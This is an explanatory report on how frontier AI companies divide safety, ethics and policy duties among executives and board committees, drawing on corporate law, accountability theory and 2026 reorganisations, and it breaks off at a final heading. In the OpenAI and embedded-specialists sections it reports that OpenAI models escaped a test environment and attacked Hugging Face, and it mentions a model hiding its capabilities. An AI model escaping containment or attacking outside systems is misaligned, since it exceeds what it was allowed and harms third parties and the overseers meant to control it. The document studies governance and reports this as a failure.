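# How AI Labs Divide Responsibility for Ethics and Governance Among Executives and Board Committees

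## What it means to be responsible and accountable inside an AI company

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the others include Microsoft, Meta and xAI. For each new model, they have to decide whether it is safe enough to release, what people may use it for, and what to tell governments about it. Inside the company, these decisions are made by people such as the chief executive, the head of safety, the policy chief, and a staff group that reviews test results. A board of directors, often with its own committees, oversees them, and at some companies an outside body helps choose the directors.

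Outsiders can learn little from job titles alone. One head of safety may be able to hold back a model, while another can only write a memo about it. Part of the difference comes from company law.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

The shareholders who own a corporation elect its directors and can sell their shares if they dislike the results, but they do not run the company. Most of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the board is responsible for choosing officers. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a lawyers' guide to Delaware law, cites a 2015 case in which the court held that shareholders could not rewrite a company's by-laws to let themselves appoint and remove its officers, even with enough votes to pass the change.

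The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places all of a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. The board appoints and supervises the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers who run the company from day to day) and makes the largest decisions itself, such as selling the company. The Code leaves the officers' titles and duties almost entirely to the company's by-laws and the board's resolutions, though it requires one officer to keep the minutes. It does not mention a chief safety officer, so the company's own documents determine what powers that officer has.

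A board can also delegate work to a committee of directors. The committee can use nearly all the board's powers, as far as the board's resolution or the by-laws allow, but it cannot change the by-laws or approve matters that need a shareholder vote. A board could therefore give a safety committee the power to stop a release. A group of employees has only the authority that management or the board delegates to it, even if the company calls it a committee or a council.

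A board that hands over a task still has to watch how others carry it out. Delaware courts let directors delegate as long as they can review what happens, Practical Law explains, but directors may not abdicate. To tell the two apart, judges look at why the board delegated the task, whether the person who received it had a known conflict of interest, and whether the directors kept the ability to discuss or approve the result. Suppose a board lets the chief executive decide on every release. That is ordinary delegation if the directors get reports and can take a decision back. If they never ask and have no way to intervene, it starts to look like abdication, and a court may treat it as evidence of disloyalty. The rule makes sense given who can remove whom: shareholders cannot dismiss an officer, so if the directors stop looking, nobody with authority over the officers is looking at all. (The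 directors' legal duty of oversight, with its own line of cases, builds on this.)

The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and committees report to them. Part-time directors have to rely on these reports because they cannot rerun a company's safety tests. But this means a board can meet its legal duties and still know mostly what its executives have chosen to tell it.

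Anthropic and some other companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interest and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The article, written by Anthropic's outside counsel, also describes the trust that elects some of the company's directors.

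The form gives directors a lot of discretion. A balancing decision satisfies their duty if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. On those terms, a board could delay a profitable model or release a risky one. Directors of ordinary corporations have some of this freedom too, because they have no strict duty to maximise profit. They can give up some revenue if they can connect the choice to a rational business purpose.

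### Safety, ethics and public policy

Companies often put "safety", "responsibility" and "ethics" in the same job title, and the words then cover at least three kinds of work.

The narrowest is the control of severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging the systems it works on. Frontier developers handle these through a safety framework, a published policy for assessing such risks and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the Oxford research group GovAI. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with it. Early versions matched each level of dangerous capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic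 committed to pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and added regular Risk Reports, in which the company sets out the overall risk and its reasons for going ahead. A safety framework is therefore mostly a set of promises that a company makes and can rewrite. Williams and Freund came to favor the new version on balance, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

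Ethics is broader and covers which uses a company forbids, how a model should behave in conversation, and how it affects the people who rely on it. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user to cut off their friends has done harm, but it may pass every test for weapons and sabotage. Public policy is a separate responsibility. The executive in charge, often called the head of global affairs, decides which laws the company supports or opposes and manages its dealings with governments.

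A body's specific responsibilities matter when comparing AI companies. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023, later revised) described OpenAI's Preparedness team as responsible only for catastrophic risks, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with the company's ethics principles. As far as public information showed, this was still the case in 2024. The two bodies therefore had different jobs and were not equivalent as each company's "safety body", and neither was responsible for managing risk as a whole.

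The three kinds of work affect one another. Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment because holding back alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. If that is right, how hard the company lobbies for rules that bind everyone also affects safety, so a policy chief can change the level of risk without seeing any test results. Williams and Freund think the company has lobbied less than its own argument calls for.

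### What accountability requires

Companies like to call themselves accountable. Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for an organisation that behaves openly and well, from accountability as a mechanism through which somebody can call the organisation to account. Only the mechanism is useful for comparing companies, because one can look for it in documents and events.

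Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or an institution. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about this final condition. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences don't have to occur, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. A veto also counts, where the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself, since an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still pass findings to a parliament that can.

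Publishing information such as test results does not make a company accountable unless a particular body has the job of reading it and the authority to question the company about it. Public benefit corporations have a similar gap. Anthropic's directors must weigh the good of humanity, but under the Delaware Code this gives them no duty to any outside person. Only shareholders above a set threshold (2% of the shares, or a lower bar at listed companies) can sue over how directors balance that good against other interests. The company must report its progress to shareholders at least every two years, but it does not have to report to the public unless its own rules require it.

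Bovens wrote about the European Union, using ministers and commissioners as examples, but his definition carries over to companies fairly well because in both settings people answer to those who gave them authority. A research lead answers to the chief executive, who answers to the board, which answers to the shareholders. Everyone in the middle is both an actor accountable to those above and a forum for those below. Companies also share what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who was responsible for it.

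Four questions follow from the definition, and one can put them to any post, staff group or committee:

1. Who decides? Without a name there is no actor, and the problem of many hands takes over.
2. Who can stop it? A forum with a veto can make its judgement count before the harm is done.
3. Who must be told? The actor has to owe the explanation to someone in particular, who can then ask for more.
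4. What follows if they fail? If the answer is "nothing", the rest is only reporting.

The question about stopping goes slightly beyond Bovens's concept of accountability. He treats accountability mainly as explaining oneself afterwards, and he distinguishes it from control, which includes direct orders. An investor who ends a product by withdrawing money has controlled the company without holding anyone to account. A veto over a release is relevant to accountability when the people who want the release must first justify it to whoever holds the veto.

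### The three lines model and internal audit

Bovens's definition helps people recognise accountability but does not cover how to build it. Banks and other large companies mostly use the three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes what the model would look like in an AI company.

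The first line is the people who make the product, from the lead of a single research project up to the chief technology officer or chief scientist. They create the risk, so they have to manage it. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between two executives, because that dilutes it. The second line is specialists, typically a risk team and a legal and compliance team, who help the builders and also check and challenge them. A chief risk officer would answer for the whole process. The third line is internal audit, a team outside the management chain that examines the work of builders and specialists and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

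According to Schuett, safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk, and he would generally avoid giving them that role, even though they seem to fit naturally in the second line. This is a problem for AI companies because those teams have much of the relevant expertise.

Schuett found no high-quality study testing whether the model reduces harm, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The closest evidence he found covered only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions. Critics he cites object that the people who build products are rewarded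 for launching them, that the specialists who should challenge them may be too close to them or know too little, and that when several people are in charge, each can assume another is handling a problem. Schuett's own case rests largely on plausibility. He argues that a company will probably leave gaps if it never assigns these jobs, and will probably miss some methods that do not work if it never checks them.

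His later article focuses on internal audit and starts from the board's dependence on what executives tell it. A chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risk is. Schuett applies this to the safety frameworks, which at the time all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. An auditor could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read the files to see whether those people had followed the framework in substance or only as a formality. Staff who feared retaliation could also bring their concerns to the auditor.

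Schuett concedes that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. The managers' influence seems the most serious problem, because a captured auditor would falsely reassure the directors, which may be worse than giving them no assurance. He proposes adding external auditors while keeping the internal ones.

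In 2024 he could find no frontier developer with an internal audit function of this kind. Large technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, did have internal auditors, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap. Outside experts were testing particular models and security controls, but there was little evidence that anyone was checking how the companies were governed or whether they followed their own frameworks. Governance audits examine who holds which decision, how a dispute moves upward, and who can override a safeguard. In the paper's comparison, they cost the least and stay valid the longest. Audits of the models themselves give the most direct view of the danger, but they go out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change.

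### A failed test a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in a week. Its framework requires the model's filter to block requests for help making a dangerous virus, with at most one miss in 200 attempts. Testers find six misses in 200.

The research lead and the product lead are responsible for the model, so fixing the problem is their job. They find the cause, retrain the filter and run the same 200 prompts again. This time only one gets through, and they want to keep the date.

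The risk team suspects that the filter has learned only those 200 prompts, so the team writes 200 new ones, and five get through. It sends both results to the chief executive and recommends waiting. If somebody suggests that five in 200 was always a reasonable limit, the risk team's job is to object.

At this company, the chief executive makes the release decision. She compromises by approving a launch on Tuesday to 50 vetted customers and a general release once the filter passes. This is a risk acceptance, a decision that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the record should include her name and reasons.

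Internal audit has no vote on these decisions. It checks afterwards whether people followed the process, including whether the second test came before the decision and whether anyone edited the limit that week. It also compares the one-page note the directors received about the launch with the test log, to see whether the note included the five misses or only the one. Internal audit reports its findings directly to the board's audit committee, not through the chief executive.

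Whether anyone could have stopped the chief executive depends on the company's documents. A committee of directors could have, if the board had given it that power. The full board could have stepped in too, but only if somebody had told it before Tuesday, so a framework needs to name who hears about a failed test and how soon. If she had hidden the five misses, the board could dismiss her. But if the risk team had reported to the product lead, whose bonus depended on the launch date, the five misses might never have reached her, and she would have signed off on the one.

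## Executives who hold the safety and ethics duties

It can be hard to find out which executive holds a company's safety post and whom they report to. Anthropic has an officer with written powers, and OpenAI has a head of safety who works under a research executive. Google DeepMind divides the job between two councils, and Microsoft places it close to its legal team. The frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 do not name anyone. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people with authority over safety also help to build the models.

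### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer with its first safety framework in 2023 and kept it in the versions that followed, as Williams and Freund note. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains the latest job description. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy a model based on the risk assessments, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer must also ensure the work has enough resources, receive staff reports of possible breaches, and interpret the policy where its wording is unclear.

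The officer's most important power is to make the final decision with the chief executive on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, so either could block a release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not name its Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the trade site AI Productivity, co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, when Anthropic was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to run the work day to day. Kaplan probably still holds the post. He is also chief science officer, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, lists the holder of that title among those who can veto a big advance in capabilities under the 2026 version.

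Kaplan holds Anthropic's safety post alongside a large research job. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes him as guiding the long-term research agenda and overseeing the development of the underlying models with other senior technical leaders. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) lists technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction among his responsibilities. McCandlish was chief technology officer while he held the safety post, so Anthropic has twice given the post to somebody who builds models.

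The policy's governance section has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer, whom the officer reports to, or what other jobs the officer may hold. It does require that at least one board member receive any employee complaint about the officer's own conduct.

All of this covers only catastrophic risks, and other teams handle broader ethical issues. Anthropic (2025) describes a Safeguards team that tests models on the topics in its Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with them. Jack Clark, another co-founder, runs The Anthropic Institute, which studies the economic and social effects of AI. Neither has a formal role in approving a Risk Report.

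### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

OpenAI rearranged its safety work twice in the summer of 2026, and it disputes press accounts of the second change.

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, succeeding Lilian Weng. His teams worked on training models to behave as intended and on testing them for dangerous capabilities. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that he was leaving. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation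 under a research lead.

Chen presented the merger as a gain for safety, arguing that safety engineers would get a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. At that point, OpenAI also kept a separate head of preparedness, whose job was to anticipate and reduce severe risks. Dylan Scandinaro had held the post since February, when he arrived from Anthropic.

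In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and for cyber, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. The company called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Scandinaro stayed on to work on AI systems that improve themselves, as Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reported.

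OpenAI denied the Financial Times story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw the story.

In both accounts, senior researchers are responsible for separate subjects. The accounts differ mainly over whether those researchers still form a team. OpenAI's statement gave the leaders' subjects and named their boss, but it didn't mention a head of preparedness, a post the company had kept only a month earlier. It also called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". A concern about biological weapons now goes from the biology lead to Jain, then to Glaese, and presumably then to Chen before it reaches the chief executive, Sam Altman.

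Other people with related duties left around the same time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, alongside Heidecke. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, followed by its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams. Jan Leike, who had helped lead Superalignment, resigned in 2024 and publicly complained that safety had come second to products. He now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

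The safety departures at OpenAI came during a wider turnover among its top executives, so they don't show that the company was clearing out its safety staff. The chief revenue officer and the chief operating officer also left, and the head of the applications business moved to a part-time role. Some employees took the constant changes as a sign of instability. Whatever its cause, the turnover is a problem for accountability. Scandinaro led the Preparedness team for less than six months, which is hardly enough time to set a standard and be held responsible for the results.

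### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind divides the work between councils with executives at their head. In 2025 the company described a Responsibility and Safety Council, with the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King, as co-chairs. It reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, the company's published ethics rules. Shane Legg, a co-founder whose title is chief AGI scientist, leads an AGI Safety Council that looks at extreme risks from future systems and recommends safety measures. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

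Three senior people, King, Ibrahim and Legg, therefore share the main responsibility. Schuett warns that splitting it this way dilutes it, but the division has some logic because King and Ibrahim deal with whether a project is acceptable, while Legg deals with whether a powerful system could get out of control. A project that raises both problems needs both councils. If they disagree, the obvious person to decide is Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, who also runs the research.

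Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, a post Natasha Crampton held as of 2025, comes closest at any of these companies to a dedicated ethics executive. Her Office of Responsible AI writes the internal standard that product teams must follow and reviews sensitive uses of the technology. The office is part of legal and corporate affairs, under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, rather than engineering. Its rules have changed a product that customers were already using, though the example is fairly modest. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew facial analysis features that were supposed to infer people's emotions, to comply with the standard.

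Meta and xAI disclose much less. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves decisions about severe risks to senior leaders without naming them. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, runs the lab that builds the models. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI said it intended to assign a "risk owner" to each of several areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. It did not identify the owners or say whom they would report to.

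| Company | Post | Holder | Reports to | Safety or ethics duties | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan (named in 2024; not named in the 2026 policy) | Undisclosed | Approves development and deployment with the chief executive; interprets the policy and proposes changes | Chief science officer; helps oversee model development |
| OpenAI | Head of safety | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese | Leads safety systems; oversees the leads for cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | None disclosed |
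| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro until July 2026; since then undisclosed | Undisclosed | Anticipated and reduced severe risks | Scandinaro now works on self-improving AI |
| OpenAI | Vice President of Research and Safety | Mia Glaese | Presumably Mark Chen, chief research officer | Oversees the safety teams | Research |
| Google DeepMind | Chief operating officer | Lila Ibrahim (as of 2025) | Demis Hassabis | Co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council | Company operations |
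| Google DeepMind | Vice president for responsibility | Helen King (as of 2025) | Undisclosed | Co-chairs the same council | None disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist | Shane Legg (as of 2025) | Undisclosed | Leads the AGI Safety Council | Research |
| Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer | Natasha Crampton (as of 2025) | Legal and corporate affairs, under Brad Smith | Writes the internal standard; reviews sensitive uses | None disclosed |
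| Meta | No named safety post in its 2025 framework | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unnamed senior leaders decide on severe risks | Undisclosed |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for separate areas | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Reduce the risks in their own area | Undisclosed |

### Specialists inside the product teams

Mark Chen's argument for merging safety with research deserves serious consideration because safety staff have more options when they are involved early. Suppose a company is choosing the data for its next model. A biologist who attends the planning meetings can ask the team to leave out papers on making viruses more infectious. If the biologist works in a separate department, they may not see the model until it is finished and has a launch date, when the remaining options are mostly to add filters or delay the launch. Someone on the team also hears about shortcuts that never get into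 a formal report.

There is also a case for dividing the subjects. Experts who can tell whether a model helps with a biological weapon can seldom tell whether it can hack a bank, and each kind of expert may do better work among colleagues in the same field.

Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this objection. Models escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into another organisation's systems. This involved hacking, but it was also a failure to contain the models, and it raised doubts about how the company runs its tests. A cyber lead could find the models' hacking skills within the expected range, and the self-improvement lead could find nothing alarming in that field, but neither would be responsible for assessing what happens when a model skilled at hacking acts outside its limits.

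OpenAI would presumably say that combining the separate assessments is Jain's job, since the leads all report to her. That is a fair answer on paper, but whether it works depends on details OpenAI has not published, such as how many people she has for this task and how much of her time the rest of safety systems takes. A head of preparedness could work only on catastrophic risk, while Jain must also oversee the department's other work, including how a chatbot responds to an upset teenager.

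The attack happened before the end of July, when by all accounts the central team still existed. This weakens the objection somewhat, because the break-up can't have caused the attack and having a central team did not prevent it.

Chen's plan has a more serious problem when an embedded specialist disagrees with the team. If the safety lead and the research lead share a boss, that boss can settle their dispute without telling anyone higher up. Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety, and a delay that helps one may hurt the other. This is why the three lines model separates the specialists who challenge a project from the people who run it.

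Embedded specialists are also easy to remove. Microsoft once had an ethics and society team that worked with product designers to turn the company's principles into design choices. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the rest of the team while keeping its central Office of Responsible AI. Later that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into generative AI, saying this would bring them closer to the products. Neither company published evidence of whether its products became safer or less safe afterwards, so these cases are better evidence about the specialists' job security than about risk.

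A company can combine the two designs by putting specialists in every product team and keeping a small central group that reads all their findings and reports to somebody outside research. This would add a few salaries and cause some arguments. OpenAI may already have part of this arrangement in Jain's office, but she reports up through research.

### When the safety officer also builds the models

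If Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he faces the same tension alone, because he helps decide which models the company builds and then decides whether they are safe enough.

The best reason to give these duties to a chief scientist is expertise. A bank can estimate defaults from decades of loan records, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Judging a model's danger therefore depends on knowing whether the testers tried hard enough, whether the model was hiding what it can do, and what another month of training would add. A chief scientist can judge these things first-hand, while an outsider would have to ask.

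Kaplan also has more authority than an ordinary compliance officer, because researchers are used to taking direction from him. He would be hard to sideline. He owns 242.4 million shares, slightly more than the chief executive's 240.6 million, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. He is also one of seven founders behind a special share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters once the company lists, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains.

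Those shares also give Kaplan a financial reason not to delay a model. Each dollar of the share price is worth about $242 million to him, and a delay could lower the price by many dollars. The chief executive, who has to approve the decision with him, has the same conflict, so requiring both approvals adds a second opinion but not an independent one. A disaster would also wreck the value of their shares, but shareholders can lose only what they hold. Anthropic warns investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, and people outside the company would bear the remaining losses.

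Money may not be the main influence on him. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But judging one's own work is still difficult, because a scientist who has spent a year on a model has non-financial reasons to believe in it.

The February 2026 change to the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause, shows how the roles can conflict. Under Anthropic's current rules, the officer and the chief executive propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kaplan defended the change to Time magazine using the company's argument about competitors, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats his remarks. He may be right about competitors, but a pause would have stopped the research he directs, and as safety officer, he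 would have shared the duty to enforce it. An officer with no part in the research could have made the same argument more credibly.

Banks have rules for this problem. The Federal Reserve requires the largest American bank groups to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and whose pay does not discourage an objective view of the risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, goes further in its 2015 governance principles. It says a chief risk officer should have no responsibility for a business that earns revenue and should not also be, for example, the chief operating officer. It also says the board should approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer and the bank should make it public.

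No AI company in the table publicly describes a safety post with all of these protections. Kaplan's research job would break the rule on separation, and the Basel principles mention Ibrahim's post, chief operating officer, by name. Crampton is well separated from the people who build Microsoft's models, but her office reports through an executive, and the company has not described the kind of direct line to a board committee that banks must have. Jain's only disclosed job is safety, which is a point in OpenAI's favour, but her boss, Glaese, has the conflict instead. This is slightly better than having it in one person, because Jain can put an objection in writing before Glaese overrules it, which gives the company a record of the disagreement.

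The banking model has a weakness too, because an independent officer can end up with no influence. Madelyn Antoncic was chief risk officer at Lehman Brothers while the investment bank was taking ever larger risks in property, before its collapse in 2008. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that she objected and Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government regulators. Kaplan would have been harder to sideline in this way.

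Still, the conflict of interest looks harder to fix than the lack of expertise. An independent officer can ask the chief scientist what the tests mean and get a second opinion from another researcher, but a chief scientist who doubts his own neutrality can't get it from someone else. Antoncic lacked protection, which the later banking rules try to provide through the direct line to the board and the board's say over dismissal. Anthropic could adopt both measures without waiting for a law, and Kaplan could continue to advise whoever took the post.

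### Who can rewrite the ethics rules

An executive who applies a company's ethics rules may have little say over what the rules are. Google's AI Principles are an example. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published them in June 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, or anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

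Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new version in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security, among other aims. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

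The 2018 text had no procedure for amending it. Google said in it that the company would adapt its approach as it learned more, so changing the text broke none of the company's own rules. Top executives wrote both the original principles and the revision.

This changed the work of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which applies the principles, although the council itself stayed the same. Before February 2025, the principles prohibited building a targeting system for a weapon, so Ibrahim and King could have rejected such a proposal by citing the rule. Under the new text, they would have to argue that the likely harm outweighs the benefit, probably against colleagues who have a customer waiting. A prohibition gives reviewers a firmer basis for refusal than a balancing test does, though the old list was unclear in borderline cases and reasonable people can think a democracy's army should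 have good AI.

Anthropic's procedure is stricter. The board must approve any change, and the company must publish the new version and a record of the changes by the day it takes effect. But Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which removed the policy's best-known promise. Zvi concludes that the company can change the contents at any time, so outsiders are being asked to trust it. That may be a little harsh, since the process involves directors and an outside trust, but requiring board approval will not slow executives down much when the board agrees with them.

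## What global affairs and policy chiefs decide

When Google dropped its list of forbidden uses in 2025, it argued that democracies should lead in AI. Global affairs leads routinely make arguments like this to governments, and they often run communications too.

Much of the job has little to do with any particular model. A policy chief's staff meet legislators, propose amendments to bills, answer government consultations and deal with the press. In February 2026 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that Europe could slow its own growth by limiting access to foreign technology (Business Standard, *Limiting access to global technology could backfire on EU, warns Google*, 2026). In a memo on AI in the 2028 US election, Chris Lehane, who has the equivalent post at OpenAI, likened backing a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq (Stanciuc, *OpenAI’s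 policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, 2026).

Companies seldom write down where a policy chief's authority over products begins. Anthropic's release rules name the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but no policy chief. Policy chiefs can still influence a product in other ways. Their staff may have to approve the rules on what a chatbot can say, as they did at Meta. Policy chiefs also make promises on the company's behalf. If a policy chief has told a senator that outside experts test every model before release, and researchers want to skip that testing for a small update, the policy chief has a good reason to object. At Google and Microsoft, some of the staff who review AI for possible harm work in the policy chief's department.

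### Who holds the post in 2026

Microsoft gives its policy chief the most formal role in reviewing AI. Brad Smith, its vice chair and president as of January 2026, oversees legal affairs, government relations and the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report also said he led its Responsible AI Council jointly with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. None of the other four companies has publicly placed its policy chief on a comparable body.

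Google has been moving in the same direction. Walker is also its chief legal officer, and in late August 2026 Google was transferring a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to his global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). A separate Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, which makes recommendations on long-term risks. Walker is senior enough to belong to the council but may not be a member.

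Meta is dividing the work of its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who will leave in 2027. Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, reported that Dina Powell McCormick, the president and vice chairman, will take over external affairs, while C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer, will take on some policy work. Powell McCormick also jointly heads the programme that builds Meta's AI infrastructure, so she will help oversee the construction of data centres while leading the effort to persuade towns to accept them.

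At OpenAI, Lehane ran both communications and global affairs for most of 2026, after the previous communications chief left in January. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that the vacancy coincided with several public controversies, including the attack on Hugging Face. Lehane was therefore handling both legislators and the press during an embarrassing safety failure. Jill Hazelbaker was due to take over communications in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Her job also covers reputation, the brand and partnerships, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*. Lehane keeps global affairs, where the work is growing. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, linked the expansion to efforts by both US parties to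 regulate AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic appointed its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages relations with governments in the US and abroad, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. To take the job, he gave up his seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also appointed a new general counsel, a separate post, that month and gave her predecessor a role working with foreign governments, as Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reported.

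| Company | Head of the function | What the post covers | Reports to | Seat on an internal review body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Brad Smith, vice chair and president | Legal affairs, government relations, Office of Responsible AI | Satya Nadella, chief executive | Jointly led the Responsible AI Council (as of 2024) |
| Google | Kent Walker, president of global affairs and chief legal officer (as of February 2026) | Legal affairs and public policy; the global affairs organisation was due to gain the AI responsibility team in September | Presumably Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Undisclosed |
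| Meta | Joel Kaplan, chief global affairs officer, until 2027 | Public policy; external affairs then go to Dina Powell McCormick and some policy work to C.J. Mahoney | Presumably Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer | Government relations and policy; communications until Jill Hazelbaker's arrival | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, chief global affairs officer | Relations with US and foreign governments | Daniela Amodei, president | Undisclosed |

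### Should the same executive lobby and review?

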